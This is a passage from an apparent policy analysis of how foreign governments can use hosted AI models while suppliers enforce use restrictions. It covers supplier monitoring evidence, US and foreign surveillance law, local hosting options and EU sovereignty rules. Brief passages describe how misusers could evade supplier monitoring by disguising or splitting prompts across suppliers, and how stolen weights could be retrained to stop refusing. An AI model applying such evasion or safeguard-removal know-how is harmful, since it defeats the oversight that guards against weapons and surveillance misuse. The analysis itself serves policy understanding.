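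The reports also publicly show other governments that a supplier can read an official's queries and publish what it learns. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) says that Anthropic also shared intelligence from its cases with authorities and other companies where it considered this appropriate. The content therefore reached foreigners outside the supplier without a court order, which clearly fails the recipient's test.

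These investigations pose a risk even to governments that follow the rules. The access that let the supplier expose the Chinese police operation would let it see a trade ministry's negotiating position just as easily, and only the supplier's own policies protect the ministry. Governments also disagree about what counts as misuse. OpenAI presents its investigations as part of a mission to build "democratic AI" and resist authoritarian regimes. That might reassure Sweden, but a government on poor terms with Washington would wonder whether the company might one day call it authoritarian. Careful offenders can also learn from the reports to keep names, targets and internal paperwork out of their prompts, so this kind of evidence may become harder to find.

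### What each kind of evidence can reveal

A supplier has other evidence besides content, and how useful it is depends on the forbidden use.

| Evidence | Forbidden uses it could reveal | Forbidden uses it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and identity checks | Any use by a barred or unapproved agency | A new purpose within an approved agency, or official work done through a private account |
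| Billing and volume | Mass surveillance and other bulk processing | Weapons research or a single cyberattack |
| Metadata | Round-the-clock monitoring, or network scans that use outside tools | Weapons design that resembles ordinary research or programming |
| Journalists and whistleblowers | Large programmes with many participants | Small projects, and programmes in countries where sources face prison |
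| Content | Purposes, targets and methods, even in small projects | Work that users disguise or divide among several suppliers |

Contracts and identity checks work much better for rules about who may use a model than for rules about what it may be used for. If a supplier has approved a health ministry and finds that an army laboratory is sharing the account, it can tell that something is wrong without reading a query. But Microsoft knew that its customer was an intelligence agency, and its engineers were in daily contact with the unit, yet it maintains that it did not know about the surveillance. Identity checks also depend on users being honest. A police officer who opens a personal account looks like any other member of the public until something in the queries suggests otherwise.

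Billing data can reveal mass surveillance because monitoring a whole population requires so much computing. If an agency recorded a million calls an hour, as Unit 8200 hoped to, and the average transcript ran to 500 words, a model sorting them all would process 12 billion words a day. A supplier would notice that volume on the bill, though it might need an explanation to distinguish the agency from a national archive digitising its court records. By contrast, fifty questions about how a virus escapes antibodies would cost almost nothing and would not stand out among a health ministry's other queries.

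With metadata, a supplier can go somewhat further. Requests of similar length that arrive at a steady rate day and night suggest an automated system rather than officials typing queries. If the model keeps calling a tool that probes outside computers, the customer may be preparing a cyberattack, or its security agency may be checking hospitals' computers for a newly discovered flaw. Metadata can even give clues to the topic, as McDonald and Bar Or's attack on encrypted traffic showed, and a supplier has more precise records than an eavesdropper on the network. A supplier that used metadata this way could still pass the recipient's test, but many governments would regard it as reading their queries indirectly.

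Microsoft's emails and internal messages probably helped its investigators more than an AI supplier's would. Unit 8200 needed a customised part of Azure, so engineers on both sides had to discuss it. A ministry that uses a standard AI model can simply send queries, so its supplier may have little correspondence to search beyond the contract and a few requests for technical help.

Journalists and whistleblowers can explain what a programme is for, which business records usually don't show. But the Unit 8200 investigation depended on intelligence officers willing to talk and on publications able to print what they said. A supplier that waited for similar reports would catch abuses more often in relatively open societies than in closed ones, where the abuses may be worse. It would also seldom hear about a weapons project with ten trusted scientists. Microsoft's anonymous channel may bring some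 concerns to light earlier, but employees can only report what they know, and few people at an AI company would have reason to know what a foreign laboratory was asking.

A supplier therefore most needs to read queries when a project is small and specialised, because it cannot tell vaccine research from a weapons programme by the account name, the bill or the time of day. But even a supplier that reads every query sees only the work done with its own models. An engineer could ask one company's model to find a flaw in an email server and another company's model to write the program that exploits it, and neither company would see the whole plan.

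## What can the supplier's government lawfully obtain?

If a supplier can read a query, its government may be able to force the supplier to hand it over. US investigators can demand stored data for a criminal case under the Stored Communications Act, which the CLOUD Act extended to data held abroad. US intelligence agencies can require a company to help them in secret under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), and they can intercept foreign communications themselves under Executive Order 12333. A foreign ministry has more reason to worry about these intelligence powers than about the CLOUD Act, the law usually named in European complaints.

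### How a CLOUD Act demand works

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 did not mention data held abroad. In 2013 Microsoft refused to give US drug investigators emails it stored in Dublin, and an appeals court sided with the company in 2016. The Supreme Court was considering the case when Congress settled the question by passing the *CLOUD Act* (2018).

The law covers companies that let people send electronic communications and companies that store or process data for the public. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that AI companies fall into at least one of these groups, although the law's drafters were not thinking of chatbots. She writes that courts have for more than 20 years treated what people type into websites as communications, even though only a computer receives it. She thinks the protected content includes the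 model's answers. Federal investigators seem to agree that the law covers AI companies. A Homeland Security agent cited it when he sought a warrant for ChatGPT queries from OpenAI, though Pfefferkorn notes that he may have just copied standard wording. The FBI has also used a warrant to obtain a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's model.

A US court must also have jurisdiction over the company, which it clearly does if the company is based in California. According to a memo on the Act by the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2024), the US government would have to show that a European company has a continuous and systematic presence in the United States or sufficient contacts with it. In *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty*, the law firm CMS considers that a European company with American customers would be covered, as would the European subsidiary of an American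 parent.

A company subject to the law must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether inside or outside the United States. Swire (2020) explains in *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* that this makes control rather than location the deciding factor. If an American supplier keeps a Swedish ministry's queries on a server in Stockholm, but its engineers in California can open them, the supplier very probably controls them.

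Investigators still need the same legal papers as they would for data stored in Texas. To get a warrant, they must show a judge probable cause to expect evidence of a crime and specify what they want. The 1986 law allows a subpoena or a lesser court order for some content, including older messages. But since an appeals court ruled in 2010 that the US Constitution protects the content of emails, large providers have generally insisted on a warrant. OpenAI's policy is to release content only in response to a valid warrant or its equivalent.

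The supplier can then comply or object. Under the CLOUD Act, it can file a motion to quash if it reasonably believes that the customer is neither a US person nor a US resident, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a country that has an executive agreement with the United States. The supplier normally has 14 days to file, and it does not have to produce the data while the court decides unless the court finds an urgent need. The right to file belongs to the supplier, so a ministry could not use it if the supplier chose not to.

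The court can cancel or narrow the order only if disclosure really would break the foreign law, the customer really is foreign and the interests of justice favour the change. To judge the last point, it carries out a comity analysis, which weighs respect for another country's laws against the needs of the case. The Act tells the court to consider:

- the interests of the United States, including those of the investigators
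- the foreign government's interest in preventing the disclosure
- the penalties that the supplier or its staff would face abroad
- the customer's location, nationality and ties to the United States
- the supplier's own ties to the United States
- how important the information is to the investigation
- whether investigators could get it in time by a less harmful route
- the interests of a foreign authority, if the United States is acting on its behalf

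### Who benefits from an executive agreement?

Only the United Kingdom and Australia have executive agreements in force under the CLOUD Act, according to Chavez. Neither Sweden nor the EU has one, so a supplier that receives an order for a Swedish ministry's queries cannot use the Act's motion to quash or modify it. The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement Access to Overseas Data Under the CLOUD Act* explains that the supplier can still rely on older judge-made principles of comity, which the Act preserves. CMS knew of no cloud provider that had needed to test those principles in court.

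CLOUD Act agreements exist mainly to help police. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, each side removes the legal barriers that would stop its companies from complying with the other's orders, so investigators can use their own country's procedures instead of asking the other government for assistance. The Act requires the foreign partner's orders to concern serious crime and name a specific person, account or device. Those orders may not target Americans or anyone in the United States. The Act does not set equivalent limits on American orders, so a partner has to negotiate any it wants.

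The one clear benefit of an agreement for a recipient state is that a supplier under a secrecy order may still tell the state's designated authority that US investigators have demanded the content of one of its nationals or residents. But the state must also lift restrictions that would prevent companies from answering valid US orders. Since the motion to quash depends on a conflict with the state's law, signing an agreement makes the motion available but may remove the law it needs to succeed.

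### Two mistakes about the CLOUD Act

The Act doesn't permit bulk searches, although critics sometimes describe it as giving Washington free access to everything American companies hold. An official who only wanted to know Sweden's position in a trade negotiation could not lawfully use it, because a negotiating position is not evidence of a crime. Prosecutors might use it if they suspected that someone at the ministry had taken a bribe from an American company. Even then, according to CMS, they would need approval from the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs to seek data held abroad. Under 2017 guidance, prosecutors should also approach the customer before the provider, according to Chavez. These are internal policies that the department can change, and the Act does not exempt a foreign government's data.

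A data centre at home does not put data out of legal reach, because access depends on whether the supplier controls the data rather than where the server is. An American court could therefore still order OpenAI to produce queries that it has promised to store and decrypt in a chosen region. A ministry can better protect its archives by keeping the encryption key, since the Act does not require companies to decrypt data and a supplier without the key can produce only scrambled files. But on ordinary hardware, the supplier still has to decrypt each new query to answer it.

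### Surveillance under Section 702

Section 702 of FISA lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States with the help of American companies. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write procedures for choosing targets and handling the results. A special court, which normally sits in secret, reviews the procedures and can approve them for up to a year. The agencies then choose individual targets without seeking the court's approval for each one, and send companies directives that require their assistance. The programme collects the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year, according to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026). The government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing contains material from the programme.

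The US government need not suspect its targets of anything. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), the legal definition of foreign intelligence includes information about a foreign power that relates to US foreign affairs. A trade ministry's fallback position on tariffs fits that description. In 2014 the Washington Post published a leaked, court-approved list from 2010 of 193 countries whose governments the National Security Agency could collect information about. The list left out only Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the closest US intelligence partners.

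AI suppliers probably have to assist with surveillance under Section 702. The law covers the same two groups of companies as the Stored Communications Act, plus others that can access communications in transit or storage. In 2024 Congress added almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as homes and restaurants. The court keeps its orders secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether an AI company has received a directive.

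Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to renew it, but surveillance under it continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing directives remain binding until they expire. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reportedly approved the current procedures in March 2026, and agencies can keep collecting until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). Companies that refuse to help risk fines of $250,000 a day (Michigan Public, 2026).

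In November supporters hoped to renew the power before the new Congress takes office. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan by Senator Mike Rounds to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Opponents want major reforms first. Their main demand is a warrant requirement for searches of the collected material for information about Americans, which would not protect a foreign ministry. One Senate bill would also narrow the range of companies that must assist, which might matter more to AI suppliers and their foreign customers.

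If Congress does nothing, US agencies will generally need an individual order under Title I, the original part of FISA, for each target whose communications they collect inside the United States. They must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent and uses the service they want to monitor. This is much harder to show for a private citizen than for a foreign ministry, because FISA defines a foreign government and its components as foreign powers. The agency would only need to show that the ministry uses the model.

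Title I also lets the attorney general authorise some surveillance without a court order, for up to a year, of channels that only foreign powers use. Someone might argue that this covers an AI platform reserved for a single government, but the argument looks weak because an American company is at the other end of the channel. A state negotiating for a private platform should still ask its lawyers about it.

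### Collection without the supplier's help

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, sets the general rules for US intelligence agencies. It lets them tap networks abroad without a company's assistance or a court's approval, but it does not let them compel a supplier. An agency that tapped a cable outside Stockholm would collect a ministry's queries only in encrypted form.

Agencies can get more where traffic is unprotected. In 2013 the Washington Post reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the National Security Agency had tapped the links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres abroad. The companies encrypted traffic between their users and their servers, but not all of the traffic between servers. Both expanded their encryption afterwards. An AI supplier that runs models in several countries also needs to encrypt its internal links.

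| Legal route | What US authorities need | What the supplier must do | Reach if the supplier keeps no queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored Communications Act, as extended by the CLOUD Act | Usually a warrant based on probable cause of a crime | Produce data it controls, anywhere | Metadata, but no past queries |
| FISA Section 702 | A foreign target abroad and court-approved general procedures | Assist in secret | Possibly new queries as they arrive |
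| FISA Title I | Probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent | Assist in secret | Possibly new queries as they arrive |
| Executive Order 12333 | Authority within the executive branch | Nothing | Whatever agencies can intercept and decrypt |

For a foreign ministry, FISA is the most important of these laws. It is designed for the kind of information diplomats produce, and it lets the US government obtain from the supplier text that is encrypted everywhere else on its route. Section 702 is the easiest authority to use until March 2027, and Title I would remain available afterwards. A health ministry's unpublished vaccine research might also interest an intelligence agency, especially if the agency suspected a weapons programme. The CLOUD Act matters more to individual officials and state-owned companies that might become involved in a US criminal case.

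### The limits in Executive Order 14086

In October 2022 President Biden issued Executive Order 14086, partly to persuade European courts that Europeans' personal data would be safe in the United States. The order lists the purposes for which US agencies may collect foreign communications, forbids others, such as suppressing dissent, and requires collection to be necessary and proportionate to an intelligence priority. It also created a Data Protection Review Court to consider foreigners' complaints.

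The order does little to protect a foreign ministry, because it permits agencies to collect intelligence to understand foreign governments. The president may also update the list of permitted purposes, according to LegisTrack's summary. The order forbids agencies to collect foreign companies' secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage, but it doesn't give a government's negotiating position the same protection.

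The review court hears complaints about individuals' personal information, so a ministry could not bring one to protect its policy papers. Even a successful complainant would not learn whether US agencies had monitored them. The court tells complainants that it either found no violation or ordered a suitable remedy, without indicating which.

The order may also be fragile. Chavez points out that the next president could repeal it. The EU's General Court upheld the data-transfer arrangement that depends on the order in September 2025, but an appeal is pending. Lawyers disagree about how much the US Supreme Court weakened that arrangement in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case on the president's power to dismiss the heads of agencies that Congress had meant to be independent. Neal Gerber Eisenberg's *The Impact of Trump v. Slaughter on the EU-US Data Privacy Framework* treats the case as a challenge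 to the independence the EU had relied on. IAPP's *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress* argues that the complaints system survives. The dispute matters a great deal for citizens' data, but even a fully independent court would apply an order that allows the United States to spy on foreign governments.

### How often do US authorities use these powers?

Companies' transparency reports suggest that criminal investigators rarely demand foreign organisations' content. CMS reports that in the second half of 2024 Microsoft received 173 law enforcement requests worldwide for enterprise cloud customers' data, and gave US authorities content belonging to five non-American enterprise customers whose data was stored outside the United States. None of them were in the EU or its close trading partners. Amazon's report for the first half of 2025 stated that its cloud business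 had given the US government no enterprise or government content stored outside the United States since it began counting in 2020. AI suppliers have a shorter record, but Pfefferkorn calls the number of demands that OpenAI receives "shockingly minuscule" for a company of its size.

According to Chavez, a newer Microsoft report, for the second half of 2025, discloses that the company produced content belonging to a European enterprise customer. Such cases are still very rare relative to the size of Microsoft's customer base, but the report shows that European customers are not exempt.

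On 10 June 2025, Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. A senator asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data that public bodies had entrusted to it to US authorities without France's agreement. Carniaux said he could not, but that this had never happened. He explained that Microsoft contests requests it considers unfounded but must comply with valid ones.

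The answer only described the law accurately, though French critics took it as an admission. It covered stored data and ordinary legal demands, and any honest American supplier would have had to say the same. The second half of his reply is less reassuring, because a clean record depends partly on what US authorities have chosen to request.

The figures are also much less informative about intelligence demands, because US law allows companies to report national security demands only in broad ranges and after a delay. A company that has received none may have to report "0 to 499", the same range as a company that has received 400. The published figures therefore support the view that prosecutors seldom seek foreign institutions' data, but a foreign ministry cannot learn from them how often intelligence agencies do.

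### What zero data retention changes

Zero data retention protects past queries from a later order for stored data. Suppose US investigators serve a warrant on 10 March for the account of the health ministry scientist who asked about the virus. A supplier with a 30-day log could hand over everything she had asked since about 8 February, while one with zero data retention would have only metadata. This protection is considerable in criminal investigations, since most of them concern past events.

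However, a supplier can keep its promise to delete data only if the law allows it. In May 2025, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT users' queries, despite its privacy policies, because the New York Times and other publishers might need them as evidence in a copyright case (Lubbe and Epstein, 2025). OpenAI said the order did not apply to customers with zero data retention, and its duty to keep new queries ended that September. But the case shows that a court can make a supplier keep data it had promised to delete, even in a dispute that does not involve the customers.

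Zero data retention gives much less protection against surveillance of live traffic. To intercept that traffic in a criminal case, investigators need a wiretap order, which is harder to get than a warrant for stored data. Under FISA, however, agencies can collect communications in transit as well as in storage, and a company that receives a Section 702 directive must provide the help needed to carry it out. With an order served on 10 March, the government might collect the scientist's questions from that day on, even though the supplier kept no copy.

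It is unclear how far an AI supplier's duty to help its government would extend. A company could argue that the law does not oblige it to build a new system for copying queries. That argument is harder to make if its classifiers already examine every query, because software that could forward the readable text is already processing it. Monitoring that helps a supplier enforce use restrictions can therefore make it harder to keep the recipient's queries confidential.

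### Comparable powers in other countries

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. It does not require intelligence agencies to get a court's approval first. The Data Security Law of 2021 adds a duty to cooperate when police or state security agencies need data for national security or a criminal investigation. It also forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without the Chinese government's permission. Chinese officials say that companies need only act within the law and do not have to break other countries' laws. But a foreign ministry that used DeepSeek's own hosted service, which stores its data in China, could not test that assurance in an independent court.

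Britain has counterparts to both American systems. Under a 2019 law, a court can order someone who operates abroad to produce electronic data for a criminal case. The Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 lets intelligence agencies intercept overseas communications in bulk, with a warrant issued by a minister and approved by a senior judge. Ministers can also require a company to maintain the ability to remove encryption it has applied. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest cloud storage protection from British users after the government reportedly imposed such a requirement on it. American suppliers may therefore receive orders from the British government as well as their own.

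In France, home of the AI company Mistral, the prime minister can authorise surveillance of communications sent or received abroad. An independent commission oversees this surveillance, but no judge has to approve each operation in advance. French law allows it for major foreign policy, economic, industrial and scientific interests. On paper, the economic, industrial and scientific grounds go further than the American Executive Order 14086, which forbids collecting trade secrets for companies' benefit. A Swedish trade ministry that replaced OpenAI with Mistral would escape some American powers, but it would put its queries within reach of the French government, which has its own interests in EU trade policy. Sweden may still prefer Mistral because it shares a court system and many treaties with France.

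In criminal cases, EU law protects foreign governments' data in a way that the CLOUD Act does not. Since 18 August 2026, investigators in almost every member state have been able to order data directly from providers elsewhere in the Union. But if a provider holds the data as part of infrastructure it supplies to a public authority, only investigators in that authority's own country may issue the order. French prosecutors, for example, could not use this procedure to get a Swedish ministry's queries from Mistral. The rule does not bind intelligence services.

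A supplier can also face orders for data from countries other than its own. In September 2025 a court in Ontario ordered the Canadian subsidiary of OVHcloud, a French company, to give Canadian police subscriber and account data connected with servers in France, Britain and Australia. The company argued that its subsidiary had no access to the data and that disclosure would break French law, and it has asked for judicial review. The order did not cover content, but a ministry that chooses a supplier for its nationality still needs to ask where else the company does business and whether staff there can access the ministry's queries.

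## Does hosting the model in the recipient's country solve the problem?

A local data centre does little by itself to keep a ministry's queries from a foreign government, because laws such as the CLOUD Act depend on who controls the data. Local hosting helps when it also takes control away from the supplier. Five arrangements do this to different degrees, and the more control the recipient state gains, the harder it generally is for the supplier to detect forbidden uses.

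| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can read queries | Who can update or stop the service | Can the supplier monitor use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local data centre run by the supplier | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier | Yes, as if the model ran abroad |
| Sovereign cloud with local staff and customer-held keys | Supplier, usually through a local subsidiary | The subsidiary's staff, and the parent if it can direct them | Supplier, though the customer can lock its stored data | Yes, within the contract's privacy terms |
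| Local company running licensed technology | Local company | Local company | Local company, but the supplier makes new versions | Only through what the local company reports |
| Disconnected installation | Recipient state | Recipient state | Recipient state, but the supplier makes new versions | Hardly at all |
| Open-weight model on the state's own computers | Anyone who downloads them | Recipient state | Recipient state | No |

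### Services that the supplier still runs

OpenAI for Countries, which began in May 2025, helps finance data centres that can run OpenAI's models inside a partner country. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18 of the programme's initiatives were under way in June 2026, about half of them linked to Stargate, OpenAI's infrastructure project. Partner governments can adapt the models to local languages and needs but cannot inspect or alter the underlying systems.

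If the health ministry's scientist sent her question about the virus to such a data centre in her own capital, OpenAI's software would still decrypt it, check it for misuse and answer it. The query would no longer cross foreign cables, which helps against wiretapping, but American authorities could still order OpenAI to hand it over. The arrangement therefore meets the supplier's test much better than the recipient's.

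A sovereign cloud adds restrictions on who operates the service. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud is separate from the company's other infrastructure, and only EU residents run it. But Amazon still owns it through German subsidiaries, and Meinhardt and colleagues judge that this gives weaker legal protection than ownership by a local partner.

Microsoft lets customers of its sovereign cloud keep their encryption keys outside its systems and withdraw access at any time. A ministry can so make its stored files unreadable to Microsoft, but not the new questions it sends to a model. Microsoft and Amazon also promise to contest orders to suspend their European services, and to pay compensation if they disclose data in breach of EU privacy law. Meinhardt and colleagues interpret these promises as an admission that American jurisdiction still applies.

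The supplier state can also stop the service. After the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, he reportedly lost access to his Microsoft-hosted email. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect him. According to Chavez, the company corrected this testimony after reports that it had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose the service entirely.

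Microsoft has committed to keeping a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it has to stop service. That might keep email and storage running, but a ministry that relied on a hosted AI model would also need the model's weights.

### Local companies that run foreign technology

In France, two companies sell American cloud technology under French control. Thales, a defence and technology group, owns most of S3NS, which uses Google's technology. Bleu, a joint venture of French telecoms and IT companies, uses Microsoft's. Local staff run the machines and manage access. If Google's employees cannot open a ministry's files, Google cannot hand them over when an American court asks for them.

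This protection depends on the local company as well as the American one. Thales has a large business in the United States, so an American court might have jurisdiction over it and ask whether Thales controls data held by S3NS. The local company also has to inspect updates from its American partner, since new software could create a way into the system. Without updates, the service would gradually become less secure.

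To offer a proprietary AI model this way, the supplier would have to put the weights on machines that another company administers and trust that company to enforce the use restrictions. A French operator could run safety classifiers and have its own staff review alarms, but it might hesitate to tell an American supplier that the French defence ministry had broken the rules, and French secrecy law might forbid it. The supplier's check on compliance would then depend on the independence of a company whose largest customers may include the government it monitors.

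### Disconnected installations

A disconnected, or air-gapped, installation runs inside a government building or another secure site with no link to the supplier's network, and sometimes none to the internet. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell such systems, mostly for defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure. Google's disconnected systems can run its Gemini models. The Malaysian company DNeX operates a disconnected system based on Google's technology.

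The scientist's question would stay on machines that her own government controls. The supplier would never receive it, so no foreign court could obtain it from the supplier. This arrangement can pass the recipient's test if the system is actually separate from the supplier. Meinhardt and colleagues question how isolated some of these systems are, and note that many European defence agencies may still be exposed to an American cutoff. A government would need to check maintenance connections, visiting engineers and any software that stops working unless the supplier renews its licence.

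With local hosting, the supplier loses almost all its evidence of misuse. The model may still refuse some requests because of its training, and safety classifiers can run on the same machines, but their alerts go to the government that may be breaking the rules. Officials could ignore them or switch the classifiers off. If the supplier required copies of flagged queries, foreigners could again read some of the government's queries.

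The supplier also risks having the model stolen. Stored at one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. People with physical access to the machines for years have many chances to copy it. They could then retrain the copy to stop refusing requests, give it to a weapons laboratory or pass it to another country. The supplier cannot recall a stolen copy the way it can close an account after a breach. Special hardware can make theft harder by keeping the weights encrypted outside the processor.

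The host government could send police or soldiers to seize the machines even when the supplier runs the local data centre. But trained operators who work with a disconnected system every day have much better opportunities to take the model's weights secretly.

The supplier keeps some influence because it can refuse to provide the next version. Models improve quickly, so without updates, a government's copy may be well behind the best hosted models within a year. This gives the government a reason to obey the rules, but only if it thinks the supplier might discover a breach. A small weapons project on a disconnected system could go unnoticed for as long as the people involved kept quiet.

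Suppliers therefore have good reason to offer disconnected systems only to governments they already trust. That may work for a close ally with independent courts and a free press, but it does little for states that have poor relations with the supplier's government, even though they have the most reason to hide their queries.

### Open-weight models

A government can avoid the supplier by downloading an open-weight model, whose maker publishes the weights. If a ministry runs DeepSeek's weights on its own computers, its queries do not go to China as they would with DeepSeek's hosted service. The ministry still has to check the surrounding software for outside connections and consider biases or hidden flaws in the model's answers, which testing may not find.

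As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best hosted models by some months. A ministry that drafts letters or summarises reports may hardly notice the difference. It may matter a great deal to a security team looking for flaws in a state network, because its opponents could be using a stronger model. Governments also need to consider reliability, since an export order can cut off access to a better hosted model overnight.

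Nobody can withdraw weights that a government has already downloaded, but the maker may stop publishing new ones. The government also needs its own chips and engineers. Nvidia, the American company that designs most advanced AI chips, sells complete computing centres for this purpose and also publishes open-weight models. Meinhardt and colleagues found that Nvidia had led or supported such centres in 25 countries. American export controls can still interfere with these purchases. Kazakhstan, for example, faced long delays in buying Nvidia chips for its first supercomputer.

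The maker of an open-weight model cannot monitor how governments use it or cut off their access. This also weakens the case for close monitoring of hosted models. A government planning a forbidden project can choose an open model and accept a delay of some months, while law-abiding ministries that want the best model give up their privacy. Monitoring is still useful where those months matter, as they might in cyberattacks or weapons research, but a state that a supplier turns away may still carry out its plans.

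### The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that would sort cloud services for public bodies by how well they resist foreign control. *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026) reports that the law would cover AI systems that a supplier hosts and operates remotely. The *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (European Commission, 2026) set out four assurance levels.

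| Level | Main requirements | Could a US-owned supplier qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A company established in the EU; equipment and customer data in the EU unless the public body asks otherwise; self-assessment | Yes |
| 2 | Staff and technical support in the EU; an independent audit; measures to prevent foreign access and disruption | Possible on paper, difficult in practice |
| 3 | Staff with EU citizenship; no foreign control, with an exception for approved countries | Only if the Commission approves the United States |
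| 4 | No foreign control over the company or the development of its software; stronger cybersecurity certification | No |

An American company could reach level 1 through a European subsidiary, but a Chinese company probably could not. Even level 1 excludes foreign-controlled suppliers whose home country requires them to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. Chinese rules from 2021 require companies to report flaws in their products within two days.

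Level 2 is open to foreign-owned suppliers that have taken the measures needed to prevent another country from obtaining customer data. Microsoft's representative told the French Senate that he could not guarantee such protection. The supplier must also show that its owners cannot make it apply foreign sanctions or embargoes that EU or national law does not recognise. A strict auditor could reject any American AI supplier on these grounds, while a lenient one might accept local staff, encryption and a promise to fight orders in court.

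American companies could qualify for level 3 only if the Commission found that the United States has no measures to force a supplier to disrupt its service or to block access to advanced technology. American sanctions and export controls do both. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology policy, also named the CLOUD Act as an obstacle to the strictest levels. Chavez suggests that Washington could help its companies qualify by accepting binding limits on these powers.

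The levels would also affect how suppliers enforce their use restrictions. From level 2 upwards, data generated by using the service could not leave the EU, so investigators in San Francisco could not receive a flagged query from a European ministry. The suggested audit evidence includes contracts that allow data processing only to deliver the service, so auditors would have to decide whether checking for misuse counts as part of delivery. A supplier might need to keep a separate investigation team in Europe that sends only its conclusions to the United States.

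Under the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), each member state would assess which public activities help preserve public order, in areas such as defence, policing and critical infrastructure. Bodies carrying out those activities would have to buy services at level 2, 3 or 4, and other bodies would need level 1. A ministry could depart from the rules in exceptional cases, for example if no recognised service met its needs and no adequate alternative existed, or if compliance cost too much. A security agency might use that exception to buy an American model if European ones were clearly weaker, which would leave some of the most sensitive queries under foreign control.

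The Commission argues that voluntary market choices have left Europe too dependent on foreign suppliers. Three non-EU companies control more than 70 per cent of the European cloud market, while the share of EU providers fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered. Foreign laws can require these companies to disclose data, and a foreign government's decision could interrupt public services. The Commission adds that earlier privacy rules led companies to adjust their contracts without reducing the dependence.

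Critics say the Act favours European companies, a case Peters (2026) makes for the industry association CCIA in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*. Part of the Act supports this complaint, because a country seeking level 3 approval must open its cloud market and government contracts to European suppliers, and neither condition makes a ministry's queries safer. The conditions on foreign access and cutoffs are easier to justify, since they address powers that the United States has and sometimes uses.

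Chavez objects that a European-owned service may still depend on American chips, software and models. He is right about chips, because the annexes don't cover hardware. But level 4 requires the supplier to show that no foreign company controls the design, maintenance or future development of its software. If auditors treat an AI model as software, a European company could not reach level 4 with a licensed American model whose maker controls every new version. Dependence on American chips threatens future supply more than secrecy, because a local operator can run chips it already owns without sending queries to their maker.

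Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, argue that the Act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to build up an open European alternative. Connect Europe (2026), which represents telecoms operators that could gain business from the Act, supports it but wants its sovereignty requirements to be proportionate.

The Act was still a proposal in December 2026. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) listed it as legislation in progress on 18 November, and Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements* mentions a draft report from the Parliament. The Parliament and the member states' governments must still agree on a text. The proposed rules would apply a year after the law enters into force, so they could not bind a ministry before 2028 unless lawmakers shorten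 that period.

### Data embassies

A data embassy holds one state's data in another state under agreed legal protection. Estonia, which suffered a large cyberattack in 2007, wanted copies of its essential records to survive an attack or invasion. In 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep them in a data centre there. Luxembourg's authorities may not enter the premises without Estonia's permission, and the agreement protects the equipment and data from search and seizure. The two countries wrote a separate treaty because the rules for ordinary embassies did not clearly cover servers.

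At Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg, Estonia owns the servers and controls the data, while Luxembourg provides the building, electricity and network connections, so nobody in Luxembourg needs to read the records. A hosted AI model is different because its supplier normally runs the software that reads each query. If a Swedish ministry had a data embassy in California but OpenAI operated the model inside it, American authorities might be unable to enter the room but still able to order OpenAI to produce the queries. Sweden's agreement with the United States would have to protect it from orders to the company as well as from searches of the building.

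Saudi Arabia proposed a broader version in its draft Global AI Hub Law, which its communications regulator published for consultation in April 2025. The draft describes three kinds of hub. A private hub would serve a foreign government under an agreement with Saudi Arabia. An extended hub would let a company run a data centre under a foreign country's law. A virtual hub would let a provider in Saudi Arabia host customers' data under the law of a designated foreign state. That state's courts could ask Saudi courts to help enforce their orders.

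A private hub could help a government keep its data safe from Saudi authorities. An extended hub under American law might do more for an American AI supplier, which could place its weights in Saudi Arabia with some legal protection against seizure. An extended hub would not hide a Saudi ministry's queries from the US government, because the supplier would remain under American law. Either hub would rely on Saudi Arabia to keep its word, since Saudi police and soldiers could still reach the building.

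## Can hardware hide queries from the company that runs the model?

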